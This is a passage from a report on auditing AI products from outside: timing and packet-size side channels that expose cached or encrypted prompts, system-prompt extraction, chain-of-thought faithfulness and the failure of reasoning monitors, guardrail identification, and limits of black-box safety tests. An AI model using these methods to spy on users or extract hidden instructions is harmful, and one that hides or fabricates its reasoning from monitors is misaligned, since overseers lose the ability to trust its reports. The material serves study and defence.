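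The revision removed 89 ambiguous questions and dropped the penalty for wrong answers, so tier scores can no longer be negative. This favours models that guess over models that refuse. Without a penalty, the method estimates 2.2 trillion parameters for GPT-4.1, which rarely refuses, and 538 billion for Claude Opus 4.7, which often does. With a one-point penalty and tier scores again floored at zero, it estimates 1.2 trillion for both. The two scoring rules fit the open models almost equally well, with R² values of 0.910 and 0.934, so the calibration data give little reason to prefer either set of estimates, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the actual sizes.

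## What response times and encrypted traffic reveal

An outsider can observe when each part of a reply arrives and how large it is. Security researchers call unintended sources of information like these side channels. Researchers have used response times to identify which providers reuse stored computation from one customer's prompt when answering another's. Observers who could not read the text of encrypted conversations have inferred what people were asking about from the sizes of the packets.

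### Why speed depends on the text

A language model first processes the whole prompt, which accounts for much of the wait before the reply begins, and then generates the reply one token at a time. Some optimisations, such as quantisation, speed up every request about equally. Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that newer methods save more time on some texts than on others.

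Prompt caching shortens the first stage. While processing a prompt, the model computes intermediate results, called keys and values, for each token. In nearly all chat models, these depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same 4,000 tokens, the server can reuse the stored results for those tokens and compute only the rest. When the server finds stored results for the start of a prompt (a cache hit), the first token of the response usually arrives sooner than when it finds none (a miss).

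Speculative decoding shortens the second stage. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the large model checks them all at once, which is much faster than generating them one by one. The server keeps the proposed tokens up to the first one the large model rejects. The draft model is more likely to correctly predict what follows "1 + 2 =" than what follows "log(53.5) =", so predictable passages come out faster.

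Streaming exposes these differences, because the server sends each piece of the reply as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the text but adds only a small constant to its length, so anyone watching the connection can see the size and arrival time of every piece.

### Detecting a prompt cache

In September and October 2024, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers to find out which ones cached prompts and which customers shared a cache. They controlled all the accounts involved and timed two procedures:

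- **Miss.** An account sends 5,000 random letters separated by spaces and asks for one token of output. Two such prompts have less than one chance in 10^25 of sharing their first 15 tokens, so the server can't have a useful opening in store.
- **Attempted hit.** One account sends a random prompt up to 25 times. A second account then sends a prompt with the same first 95% and a different ending.

The null hypothesis is that the service stores nothing about the first account's prompt that affects how quickly it answers the second account. If so, both procedures produce only misses, and the two sets of times come from the same distribution.

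Gu and colleagues compared 250 times from each procedure, collected in random order, using a one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, the test compares the share of replies that had arrived by then, and takes the largest gap:

D = max over t of [F_hit(t) − F_miss(t)]

Suppose the gap between the two procedures was largest after half a second, when 80% of the replies in the hit procedure had arrived but only 45% in the miss procedure. D is then 0.35. With n response times in each set, the p-value is roughly exp(−nD²), or about 5 in 10^14 here. Gu and colleagues required a p-value below 10^-8, which takes a gap of about 27 percentage points. They used a stricter threshold when they ran several versions of a test.

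The researchers first tested for caching with a single account acting as both sender and prober, then with two users in one organisation, and finally with users in different organisations. They moved to the next level only if they had detected caching at the previous one.

| Provider and model | Widest sharing detected | Times the first account sent the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 1 |
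| Replicate, Llama 3 8B | All users | 1 |
| Fireworks, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 1 |
| Deep Infra, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 5 |
| Lepton, Llama 3.1 8B | All users | 5 |
| Azure, text-embedding-3-small | All users | 25 |
| OpenAI, text-embedding-3-small | All users | 25 |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o mini | One organisation | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 Haiku | One organisation | 1 |

Eight providers cached prompts, and seven of them shared a cache among all users of at least one model. On those services, a customer with a copy of a long document could in principle check whether someone else had recently sent it. Gu and colleagues could not reconstruct unknown prompts, partly because each guess enters the cache and can cause a false hit later.

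The results for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku matched the providers' documentation, which is good evidence that the audit works. But a positive result shows only that some trace of the first prompt sped up the second reply, not where the server keeps that trace or how it uses it. The two embedding services needed 25 requests, perhaps because each had several servers with separate caches, but that is also an inference.

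Finding no timing difference is weaker evidence about caching than finding one. DeepSeek's API reported reading tokens from a cache, yet Gu and colleagues found no significant difference in its response times. In one test in *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026), cached replies from the provider Groq were slower on average than uncached ones, at 0.77 seconds against 0.46. Where a service returns cached-token counts, they are usually better evidence of caching than response times, although they come from the provider itself.

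### From a faster reply to an architecture

Gu and colleagues also used timing to make a claim about the architecture of OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, which OpenAI had not published. The model converts text into a list of numbers, as a retriever does when it indexes documents. In a decoder-only model, each token's keys and values depend only on earlier tokens, so they stay valid when the ending of the prompt changes. In an encoder, every token can influence every other, so a new ending also changes the results for the opening.

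The audit had detected faster replies when two prompts shared an opening but had different endings. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model is decoder-only. That conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The model is a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gu and colleagues state this assumption explicitly.
- The server did not simply return a stored answer. They checked this by changing the ending, which changed the numbers that came back.
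- The server saved time by reusing the model's calculations, rather than by skipping some other work, such as splitting the text into tokens.
- The reuse was exact. Some experimental caches reuse keys and values even where the preceding text differs, at some cost in accuracy. A provider might conceivably use a similar shortcut with an encoder.

Another observation makes the third assumption more plausible. When Gu and colleagues sent one prompt repeatedly, most replies took around 0.09 seconds, but some took about 0.035. The fast replies usually contained slightly different numbers, such as 0.00453 where most slower replies had 0.00455. A faster network connection would not change the numbers. Gu and colleagues suggest that the server stored its cached results at lower precision, though different hardware can also cause small numerical differences.

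The conclusion is probably right, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the hidden dimensions that OpenAI confirmed. Researchers could test it further by comparing the numbers for the same prompt after a cache hit on its opening and after a complete miss. If the numbers agreed to within rounding error, approximate reuse would be a much less likely explanation.

### Finding the part that shares the cache

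At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported their findings, and OpenAI stopped sharing the embedding model's cache between organisations. But a provider that separates its customers' caches may treat a reseller as one customer. In late 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks directly and found no sharing between accounts. When requests went through OpenRouter, which used its own credentials with each provider, separate OpenRouter customers shared caches at all three. The hit rate ranged from 4.8% of requests at OpenAI to 100% at Groq.

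Fahey then kept OpenRouter in the path but gave each customer separate provider credentials, and the sharing disappeared. This comparison supports the claim that the pooled credentials, rather than the routing software, caused the sharing.

A count of zero cached tokens can mean that two accounts don't share a cache, or that the cache never stored the prompt. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, distinguish these cases with four requests. Alice sends a new prompt, Bob sends the same one from another account, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends something unrelated. If only the second and third replies report cached tokens, Alice and Bob share a cache. If only the third does, the cache worked but Bob could not reach Alice's entry. They found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 model listings on OpenRouter.

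### What someone watching the connection can learn

An internet provider, or anyone who controls a café's Wi-Fi, can record a customer's encrypted traffic but can't send requests from the customer's account. Carlini and Nasr showed in 2024 that the delays between packets could reveal the topic of a conversation on open-source systems with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could use the delays to distinguish between particular messages or infer the user's language.

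Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues (2024), in *When Speculation Spills Secrets*, used packet sizes instead, which depend less on network congestion. When the large model accepts several draft tokens at once, the server sends a larger packet. They recorded these patterns for 50 medical questions, then tried to identify which question each new reply answered. At temperature 0.3, they were right 78% to 100% of the time across four kinds of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 20% to 40% when they trained only on similar questions.

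These experiments used systems whose decoding method the researchers knew. Inferring an unknown method from traffic is less reliable, because servers also group tokens for other reasons. *NetEcho* (2025) infers that DeepSeek's and OpenAI's services buffer their output, because some packets are unusual sizes, and that DeepSeek reuses earlier work, because a second reply came faster. It labels both explanations as speculation.

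### Whisper Leak

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an observer could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic from ordinary traffic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 models. As controls, they sent up to 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora. They added extra spaces to the prompts to reduce the chance of cache hits. They recorded the size and arrival time of each encrypted piece of traffic and trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic, keeping a fifth of the money-laundering questions for testing.

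The main measure is precision averaged over all levels of recall, where recall is the share of conversations on the topic that the classifier flags. A score of 100% means perfect separation. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, for Amazon's Nova Lite. Most of the information came from packet sizes. One type of classifier averaged 97% using sizes alone and 72% using times alone.

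McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences: adding random padding, sending tokens in batches and inserting fake packets. Each reduced the score for GPT-4o mini by only three to five percentage points. They still judged that random padding probably removes the practical risk from current techniques. They began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while other providers declined or did not reply. All the measurements predate the fixes, so they don't show how much these services leak now.

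### When the topic is rare

A high score in a balanced test can still mean mostly false alarms in real traffic. If there are N other conversations for each one on the topic, then

precision = r / (r + N × f)

where r is the recall and f is the share of other conversations that the classifier wrongly flags. Suppose the classifier finds 20% of the conversations about money laundering and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. If the two kinds are equally common, 99.5% of its flags are right. Now suppose an internet provider sees 100 conversations about money laundering and a million others. The classifier flags 20 of the first kind and 1,000 of the second, so only 2% of its flags are right. To raise that to 67%, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one in 100,000.

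McDonald and Bar Or estimated precision at this ratio of 10,000 to one. For 17 models, they report 100% precision at 20% recall, meaning the classifier could find a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms in the test. But the test had too few controls to measure such a low false-alarm rate. Even if it had included all 11,716 controls and the classifier had flagged none, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as one in 3,900, by the calculation used earlier for a chatbot with no observed failures. Precision could then be as low as 7%.

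The test may have used even fewer controls, about 2,340, or a fifth of the total. Four models had an estimated precision of 10.5% at 50% recall, which is what the formula gives for one false alarm among that many controls. With no false alarms, the lower limit on precision at 20% recall is about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or warn that their estimates are extrapolations and recommend interpreting them conservatively. But an observer who sees many conversations from the same person could combine weak evidence from each.

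### Defences that make cached replies look uncached

Separate caches prevent one customer from detecting another's prompts, but they make the server repeat work. Gu and colleagues mentioned the alternative of keeping a shared cache and delaying the replies that use it. Yan and Zhang (2026) built a defence of this kind in *Mirage*.

Mirage counts how many different continuations a user tries after the same sensitive opening. The first gets a reply at full speed, but a second soon afterwards triggers a delay, because someone guessing a secret has to try many continuations. The server still uses the shared cache, but the gateway holds the reply until nearly all uncached replies of that length would have arrived. It then delays the rest of the stream by the same amount, which preserves the intervals between tokens.

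In a test with Llama 3 8B, the first token took about 150 milliseconds for an ordinary user and 418 for someone probing the system. On a larger model, one published attack succeeded against 92.4% of its targets without a defence and 0.2% with Mirage. Delaying a reply uses no GPU time, so at high load the server handled about 1.6 times as many requests with Mirage as with separate caches.

A tester who probed this server repeatedly would see slow replies and might wrongly conclude that customers did not share a cache. A classifier given 20 measurements per prompt still scored 0.53 at separating hits from misses, where 0.5 is chance. Yan and Zhang's guarantee also depends on Mirage correctly identifying sensitive openings and estimating uncached times. The audit by Gu and colleagues might still detect the cache, because it uses meaningless letters and a new opening each time.

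*Isonomy* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) describes a defence that also covers the first probe. When a reply uses a stored opening that the customer is not supposed to share, the system delays it until an uncached reply would have been ready. It also reports the token counts and charges the price of an uncached request. Timing, metadata and bills would then all suggest that accounts had separate caches, even though they all used the same one.

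In their tests, a single probe gave an advantage over guessing of at most 0.07, on a scale where 1 is certainty, compared with up to 0.98 without protection. That may be enough to frustrate an attacker, who gets roughly one clean probe for each guess, but an auditor can keep inventing new random prompts. If the largest gap in the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test were 0.07, about 3,800 replies of each kind would give a p-value of 10^-8. If the disguise were perfect, no number of replies would be enough, and the two designs would be behaviourally equivalent. A tester who finds no difference in 250 replies should therefore report how large a difference the test could have detected, and should not conclude that the provider keeps its customers' caches separate.

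## Hidden instructions and what a product says about itself

A tester can also ask a product which model it runs on, what instructions it has and why it gave a particular answer. The model answers these questions as it generates all its other text, from what it learned in training and the input the product assembled. When neither contains the right answer, the model can still produce a fluent wrong one.

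### Name and maker

A model gets its name from its training or from the operator's system prompt, not by inspecting its weights. If a school's system prompt calls its homework chatbot "Minerva", the chatbot will probably introduce itself as Minerva, whichever company's model it runs on. If the system prompt doesn't give a name, the model's answer depends on its training data, which may include many conversations with other companies' chatbots, so it may give one of their names instead.

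*STEMMA* (Krishna and Jain, 2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for example through stories or images that led to the question of who had built the model. It held 90 or 120 conversations with each model and counted how often the model directly claimed a wrong identity. The rate ranged from 0% to 82%, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest. The rate also changed sharply between versions, falling from 61% for Kimi-K2.5 to 11% for Kimi-K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

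These rates do not apply to plain questions, which Krishna and Jain expected models to answer adequately. Some of their questions invited fiction, and a language model judged all the conversations. They checked some of its verdicts and found that it did not consistently separate direct claims from role-play or guesses, so the 82% may include some role-play and guesses.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Just Ask* that 11 of 41 commercial models named the wrong developer, and that five of the 11 named OpenAI. Only three of the 41 models were OpenAI's, so even if all three identified themselves correctly, five of the eight models that named OpenAI were wrong. Another selection of models would give a different share, but a model's claim that OpenAI made it is weak evidence by itself. StepFun's model Step3 named StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on how the question was worded. Three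 of the 11 models named the right developer after the researchers showed them information about the endpoint, but they may have just accepted the hint.

A false name is also weak evidence of where a model came from. A model distilled from ChatGPT's outputs might call itself ChatGPT, but so might one trained on web pages that included ChatGPT transcripts. Krishna and Jain describe their evidence about distillation as correlative. Statistical fingerprints are usually better evidence. The identifier in Cursor's network traffic was also better evidence, because software inserted it and it didn't depend on a model's recall.

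### Checking a recovered system prompt

A model can copy its system prompt because the prompt is part of its input. It can also paraphrase the prompt, leave parts out or add rules that nobody wrote. Zheng and colleagues classed only 2% of the prompts they recovered as verbatim. Another 29% were detailed descriptions, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines.

The easiest check is whether the model gives the same account in fresh sessions and in response to different questions. Zheng and colleagues used this consistency as their measure of success, and set their similarity threshold at 0.7 after looking at the distribution of scores. All 41 models reached it, but only 73% would have passed at 0.8 and 46% at 0.85.

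Agreement makes it less likely that the model made up a new answer each time. But a model can repeat the same false answer, just as some models always give the same wrong height for an obscure hill. Most chatbots have learned that chatbots are supposed to be helpful and honest and to decline harmful requests, so they can describe such rules whether or not an operator wrote them. A request sent through an API may contain no system prompt unless the customer supplies one, so some of the 41 models may have had little to reveal and still have passed.

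Fresh sessions stop the model from copying its earlier answer, unless the product carries memories between conversations. At a temperature near zero, repeated answers to the same question agree almost automatically. Varying the question is a better test, but the answers still come from the same model with the same training. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures agreement, not accuracy. In controlled tests, they found a correlation of 0.94 between agreement and similarity to the true prompt. Every test had a true prompt to find, so the results do not show what the score would be when there is none.

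A stronger check is to test predictions derived from the text. Suppose the homework chatbot's recovered prompt tells it to decline harmful requests and to end every answer with a practice question. Testing the first rule is uninformative because the bare model declines harmful requests anyway. To test the second, the tester asks both the chatbot and the bare endpoint 20 ordinary questions, each in a new conversation. If the chatbot ends 19 answers with a practice question and the bare endpoint ends only 2 that way, something in the product probably causes the difference.

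The conversations have to be new because the recited text stays in the old one, where the model might follow that text even if it made it up. A successful prediction supports the rule but not its exact wording, and the operator could have trained the habit into the model instead of writing an instruction. A failed prediction is not conclusive either, since models sometimes ignore real instructions.

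The best way to check hidden instructions extracted from a product is to compare them with an official copy or one that the tester can inspect locally. Zheng and colleagues made several such comparisons, including three involving command-line tools that run on the user's computer.

| Product | Reference text | Semantic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | The prompt that xAI published | 0.89 |
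| Claude Code's agent for exploring files | The prompt inside the installed software | 0.94 |
| Google's Gemini CLI | The prompt in the public source code | 0.87 |
| OpenAI's Codex CLI | The prompt in the public source code | 0.67 |

### What a similarity of 0.89 means

Semantic similarity compares the lists of numbers that an embedding model produces for two texts, here 3,072 numbers for each. The score is the cosine of the angle between the lists:

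similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are the lists, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and |a| and |b| are their lengths as vectors. If each list had only two numbers, the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3) would score (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96. Texts on the same subject tend to have vectors that point in similar directions.

So 0.89 does not mean that 89% of the recovered Grok prompt was correct, nor does it guarantee that the text was complete, that every rule had the right meaning or that the wording was accurate. A high score may require little similarity. Elsewhere in *Just Ask*, two accounts of an unnamed model scored 0.891, and both said that it was helpful, safe and honest and declined harmful requests.

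The matching details are better evidence than the score. The recovered Grok text included the prompt's policy tags, its principle of "maximal truthfulness" and information about the SuperGrok subscription. A generic guess would be unlikely to contain all of these. But xAI had already published the prompt, so Grok could have learned parts of it in training. The published prompt may also differ from the one in use during the test.

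A recovered prompt can score high even when it reverses the original instructions. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the true prompt instructs an agent to access the user's calendar, identify upcoming meetings and summarise them. One recovered version instructs the agent to refuse all three tasks. Another gives the right task in different words and a different format. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence two texts share, the reversed version scored 84 out of 100 and the faithful one 27. The reversed version also scored higher on BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words, by 96.7 to 86.5.

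Li and colleagues therefore evaluate a recovered prompt in three ways. Fidelity is how closely the text resembles the original, including its structural keywords, such as domain concepts and behavioural constraints. Functionality is whether a system running the recovered prompt produces outputs similar to those of a system running the original. Adversarial utility is how much the recovered text raises the success rate of a later attack. The functionality test should catch the reversed calendar instruction, because one agent would summarise the meetings and the other would refuse.

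Fidelity and functionality can differ considerably. On six agents that operate apps and websites, Li and colleagues' recovery method improved on earlier ones by an average of 12.2% in fidelity but 34.3% in functionality. They also found that an older method did worse as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000, and when the service showed only its final answer. A short prompt recovered from a complex agent is therefore likely to be incomplete.

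An outside tester can use the functionality test by giving the recovered text to the bare endpoint and comparing the endpoint's behaviour with the product's. The tester should also run the endpoint without the text. If it already behaves like the product, a match with the text added is not evidence that the text is genuine.

### Memory and tools

A product's description of its tools can be accurate, because many products list the available tools in the model's input. But *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) documents model outputs that list another model's abilities as their own or refer users to another service's documentation. Denials can also be wrong. For example, a model may mistakenly report that it has no memory if the software adds remembered facts to the prompt without explaining where they came from.

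A product's claims about its tools are usually easy to test by the tools' effects. To test memory, the tester mentions an invented fact, such as a hamster called Brontë-47, and asks for the hamster's name in a new conversation. A correct answer shows that the product carried the information over, but not whether it saved a list of facts or searched old conversations. To test web access, the tester puts a random number on a new web page and asks the product for it. A failure in either test is less informative, because the product may have the tool but not have used it.

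The description may also present an instruction as if it were a technical limit. Claude Code's file-exploring agent reported that it must not create, modify or delete files, and Zheng and colleagues found the same rule in the installed software. This confirms that the instruction exists, but not that the software would block the agent if it tried to delete a file.

### Reasons for an answer

The model's input contains the system prompt but no record of why the model chose a particular answer. When a user later asks for the reason, the model uses the conversation to generate an explanation that fits. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that these explanations can vary between runs and that asking for one can make the model's answers worse.

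Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This may be better evidence, because the answer can depend on that reasoning. Researchers test how complete the reasoning is by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a professor's supposed opinion. If the model switches to the suggested answer, they check whether the hint appears in its reasoning. In Anthropic's 2025 study, it appeared in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

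*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated this design with 12 open-weight models and found higher rates of acknowledging hints, from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Models acknowledged hints about stolen answer keys 79.4% of the time, but hints about their own supposed earlier answers only 35.5% of the time.

DeepSeek-R1, which Young also tested, scored 74.8%, nearly double its earlier result. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a more lenient judge and possible updates to the model, so the new figures do not show that models have become more candid. Results also depended on the judge within Young's study. For hints that quoted an expert, one method counted acknowledgement in 53.9% of cases and another in 97.3%.

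Most users see only the final answer, which mentions the hint much less often than the hidden reasoning does. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement, but a brief answer to a multiple-choice question would rarely mention sources anyway. In either case, a tester who reads only the answer will usually miss the hint's influence.

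The newest measurement avoids planted hints. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, published in October, gave small open models the records of thyroid patients and asked for a diagnosis. They removed one fact at a time and sampled at least 1,000 answers with and without it. From these they calculated the smallest share of correct answers that the fact must have influenced:

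R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

Here p₁ is the rate of correct answers with the fact and p₀ is the rate without it. If a model is right 50% of the time when given the patient's sex and 40% when not, R is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. A complete account should mention the patient's sex as a reason in at least a fifth of the correct answers.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and a note headed "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The model's reasoning almost never treated either as a reason. The analysis covered only patients for whom the model had less than a 1% chance of the right diagnosis without reasoning first, so the reasoning was not justifying an answer the model already had. The method works on groups of answers and cannot identify which individual answers the fact changed. The largest model tested had 31 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for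 much larger ones.

Written reasoning can also contain steps that the model did not use. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes models that make a mistake in their reasoning and still reach the right answer without correcting the mistake in the text. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) cites a study in which Anthropic traced the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model had fabricated some chains of reasoning to fit a given answer, which was not visible in the text.

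Self-explanations still have some value. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether reading a model's explanation helps someone predict its answer to a slightly different question. They tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions and used five models as the predictors, some of which were also among the 18. Their measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

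gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors improve from 70% to 79%, they gain 9 of the 30 points still available, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, but 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma about a driverless car, GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved into the men.

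Mayne and colleagues also found that a model's own explanations were more helpful than those of other models that had given the same answer, which suggests some self-knowledge. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no sign of such self-knowledge in a different test. They trained two small models to predict how edits to a prompt would change behaviour, and each learned to predict the other as accurately as it predicted itself. Both results may be right, because trained prediction and spontaneous explanation are different tasks.

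A tester can check an explanation without settling this question. Karvonen and colleagues do this by editing the prompt and sampling again. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 replies. The suspected cause was the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", which made the wrong range look natural. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30 replies. This shows that the names were the main cause of the mistake, but not how the model processed them.

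### Which part of the product refused

A chatbot's explanation for a refusal is especially unreliable if a guardrail was responsible. The model may never have received the question, and its explanation can only be a guess based on whatever conversation the software passes to it. External signs are better evidence of a guardrail, but each has other possible causes.

| Sign | How a guardrail produces it | What else can produce it |
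|---|---|---|
| A documented status field reports a filter | The service labels a reply that the guardrail stopped | The provider uses the same label for the model's own refusals, or other software relabelled them |
| Every refusal has the same wording | The software inserts a fixed message | A cache, a temperature near zero, or a system prompt that tells the model which sentence to use |
| The reply stops partway through | The guardrail reads the text as it appears and cuts it off | A length limit, a timeout, a lost connection or a crash |

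The status field is the most direct sign once the tester has checked it against known cases, but customers of a finished product often cannot see it and have to rely on the other two.

*Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, describes guardrails that either block content or issue a preset warning, and a refusal with fixed wording is consistent with the second kind. The tester can ask the vaccine question again in French. A model normally replies in the user's language, so an identical English refusal would suggest that software inserted the message, although the system prompt might prescribe that English sentence. Varied wording does not rule out a guardrail, because an operator can have a model write a new apology after each block.

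When a reply stops partway, the tester can ask for the same answer with a long, harmless introduction. If a guardrail reacted to a passage about growing viruses, the break should move later with it. A length limit would stop the reply after about the same number of tokens as before, and a faulty connection would break it at unpredictable points. The test is imperfect because some guardrails check text in batches and may stop the reply several sentences after the passage that triggered them.

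A second sign adds little evidence if the same software produces both, as it may with the status field and the fixed message. A status field together with a break that moves with the sensitive passage is more convincing, because an error in the field would not move the break.

Identifying which guardrail a product uses is harder still. *Peering Behind the Shield* (2025) describes AP-Test, a method that uses prompts designed to affect one guardrail and not others. It worked for four known candidates, all trained models. The study did not cover word lists or outside moderation services, and it left fully proprietary guardrails for later work. If the school's chatbot uses a filter its developer built privately, the tester may be able to show that a guardrail refused the vaccine question but not identify which one.

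## What outside testing cannot establish and what more access adds

A tester may be able to show that a private filter refused the vaccine question but have no way to find out how the filter works. With some simpler software, outsiders can use queries alone to work out which states the software can be in and how it responds in each. This depends on conditions that hold for an encryption program but mostly fail for a chatbot.

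### Learning a machine from its responses

In 1956 the mathematician Edward Moore studied what an experimenter can learn about a machine by sending it inputs and watching its outputs. Moore's machines have a finite number of internal states, and the current state and the input together determine the next state.

Suppose a school runs a scripted bot without a language model. It answers ordinary questions and refuses banned requests, and after two banned requests it refuses everything. It has three states: no strikes, one strike and locked. A single ordinary question can't distinguish a bot with no strikes from a bot with one, because both answer it. Sending a banned request before the ordinary question tells them apart, because the bot that already had a strike locks and refuses the question, while the other still answers it.

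Moore proved that if any experiment can distinguish two states of a machine with n states, some experiment with at most n − 1 inputs can. For the scripted bot, that means at most two messages. But Moore also proved that for any finite set of experiments on a machine, there is another machine that would give the same results but behave differently in some further experiment. For example, the bot might unlock itself after 1,000 more messages. To rule out all such machines, the experimenter needs to know the largest number of states the machine being tested could have.

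In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published an efficient procedure, called L*, for learning such a machine. It allows two kinds of question. The tester can ask how the machine responds to a particular sequence of inputs. The tester can also propose a complete description and ask whether it is right, and if it is wrong, the reply includes a sequence on which the description fails. The procedure has four steps:

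1. The tester tries various opening sequences, follows each with the same short tests, and records the responses in a table.
2. If two openings give the same responses in every follow-up test, the tester treats them as leading to the same state.
3. Once the table accounts for every possible next input, the tester proposes a machine.
4. If the proposal is wrong, the tester adds the counterexample to the table and continues.

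With the scripted bot, the tester would first propose a machine with one state, which always answers ordinary questions and always refuses banned requests. Two banned requests followed by an ordinary question would be a counterexample, and adding it to the table would reveal all three states. The number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample.

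With real software, nobody can confirm that a proposed description is right, so testers try a large set of input sequences instead. Standard sets guarantee the right answer only if the number of states in the software exceeds the number in the description by no more than a chosen limit. Each increase of one in that limit multiplies the number of sequences.

In 2015 Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied this approach to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. They sent protocol messages to several implementations in unexpected orders, learned a state machine for each, and looked for paths that should not exist. They found new security flaws in GnuTLS, OpenSSL and the implementation supplied with Java. The Java implementation could complete the opening exchange without the message that switches encryption on, and then accept unencrypted data. De Ruiter and Poll still had to check by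 hand whether each odd path was exploitable.

| Condition for learning the machine | TLS software | AI product |
|---|---|---|
| The tester can reset it | A new connection starts afresh | A new conversation clears the text so far, but not account-level checks, saved memories or caches |
| It accepts few kinds of input | A short list of protocol messages | Any text; a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion prompts of two tokens |
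| It has few states | A small number | Anything earlier in the conversation can affect the reply |
| The same inputs give the same outputs | Almost always | Random sampling and other users' traffic change the replies |
| It stays the same during the test | The tester can install one version and keep it | The operator or provider can change it at any time |

Some of the software around a model comes closer to meeting these conditions. A tester could try to learn a product's rules for locking accounts, or the sequence of approvals it requires before running a tool, by recording only whether each attempted action went ahead.

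Even a complete map of the scripted bot's behaviour would not reveal its code. The bot might keep a count of strikes in a database or have a separate branch of code for each strike, and the tester would draw the same diagram for both. The two versions are behaviourally equivalent, meaning that no permitted sequence of queries can tell them apart, but this depends on what the tester may observe. If the database lookup takes longer, a tester who can measure response times could distinguish the versions, unless the operator disguised the timing, as the cache defences described earlier do.

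Outside tests can reveal internal facts when an assumption rules out other explanations. Researchers were able to recover the hidden dimensions of OpenAI's models because they could assume that the last step was a single matrix multiplication. For most other parts of a model, no comparable assumption yet narrows the possibilities.

### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Testers cannot infer a small state machine that captures a chatbot's behaviour, so they have to sample that behaviour. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculated how misleading a sample can be if a model misbehaves only on requests that are rare in tests but common in use. One of the paper's examples is a person in a snowy region who buys a self-driving car that its developers have hardly tested in snow.

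The first result concerns a passive tester, who draws requests at random from a fixed test distribution. It compares a safe model with an unsafe one that gives identical outputs except on requests containing the trigger. For at least one of the two models, the tester's expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

The error is the absolute difference between the tester's estimate of the average harm per request in real use and the true value. The symbols are:

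- m, the number of test requests
- ε, the probability that a test request contains the trigger
- δ, the probability that a request in real use contains it
- L, the difference in average harm between requests with and without the trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1

Suppose one test request in 100,000 contains the trigger (ε = 0.00001), but one real request in five does (δ = 0.2). The unsafe model does the maximum harm on those requests and none on the rest, so L is 1. The true average harm is 0 for the safe model and 0.2 for the unsafe one. If the tester sends 10,000 requests, the probability that none contains the trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 0.905. In that case both models produce the same results, and any estimate must be wrong by at least 0.1 for one of them.

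The formula gives a minimum error of 0.05 × 0.905, or about 0.045, which is nearly a quarter of the unsafe model's true average harm. This figure is conservative, since a slightly tighter version of the same argument replaces the 4 with a 2 and doubles the minimum error to about 0.09.

Increasing the number of requests to 300,000 lowers the bound to 0.0025, in line with the earlier calculation of how many trials it takes to find a rare failure. But the tester doesn't know ε, and so can't tell whether 300,000 requests are enough.

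### When the tester can choose the requests

A tester who thinks of snow can take the car somewhere snowy. Srivastava's second result therefore allows an adaptive tester, who may send any request and choose each one after seeing the earlier replies. The minimum expected error in the worst case is then

(εL/4)(1 − mε)

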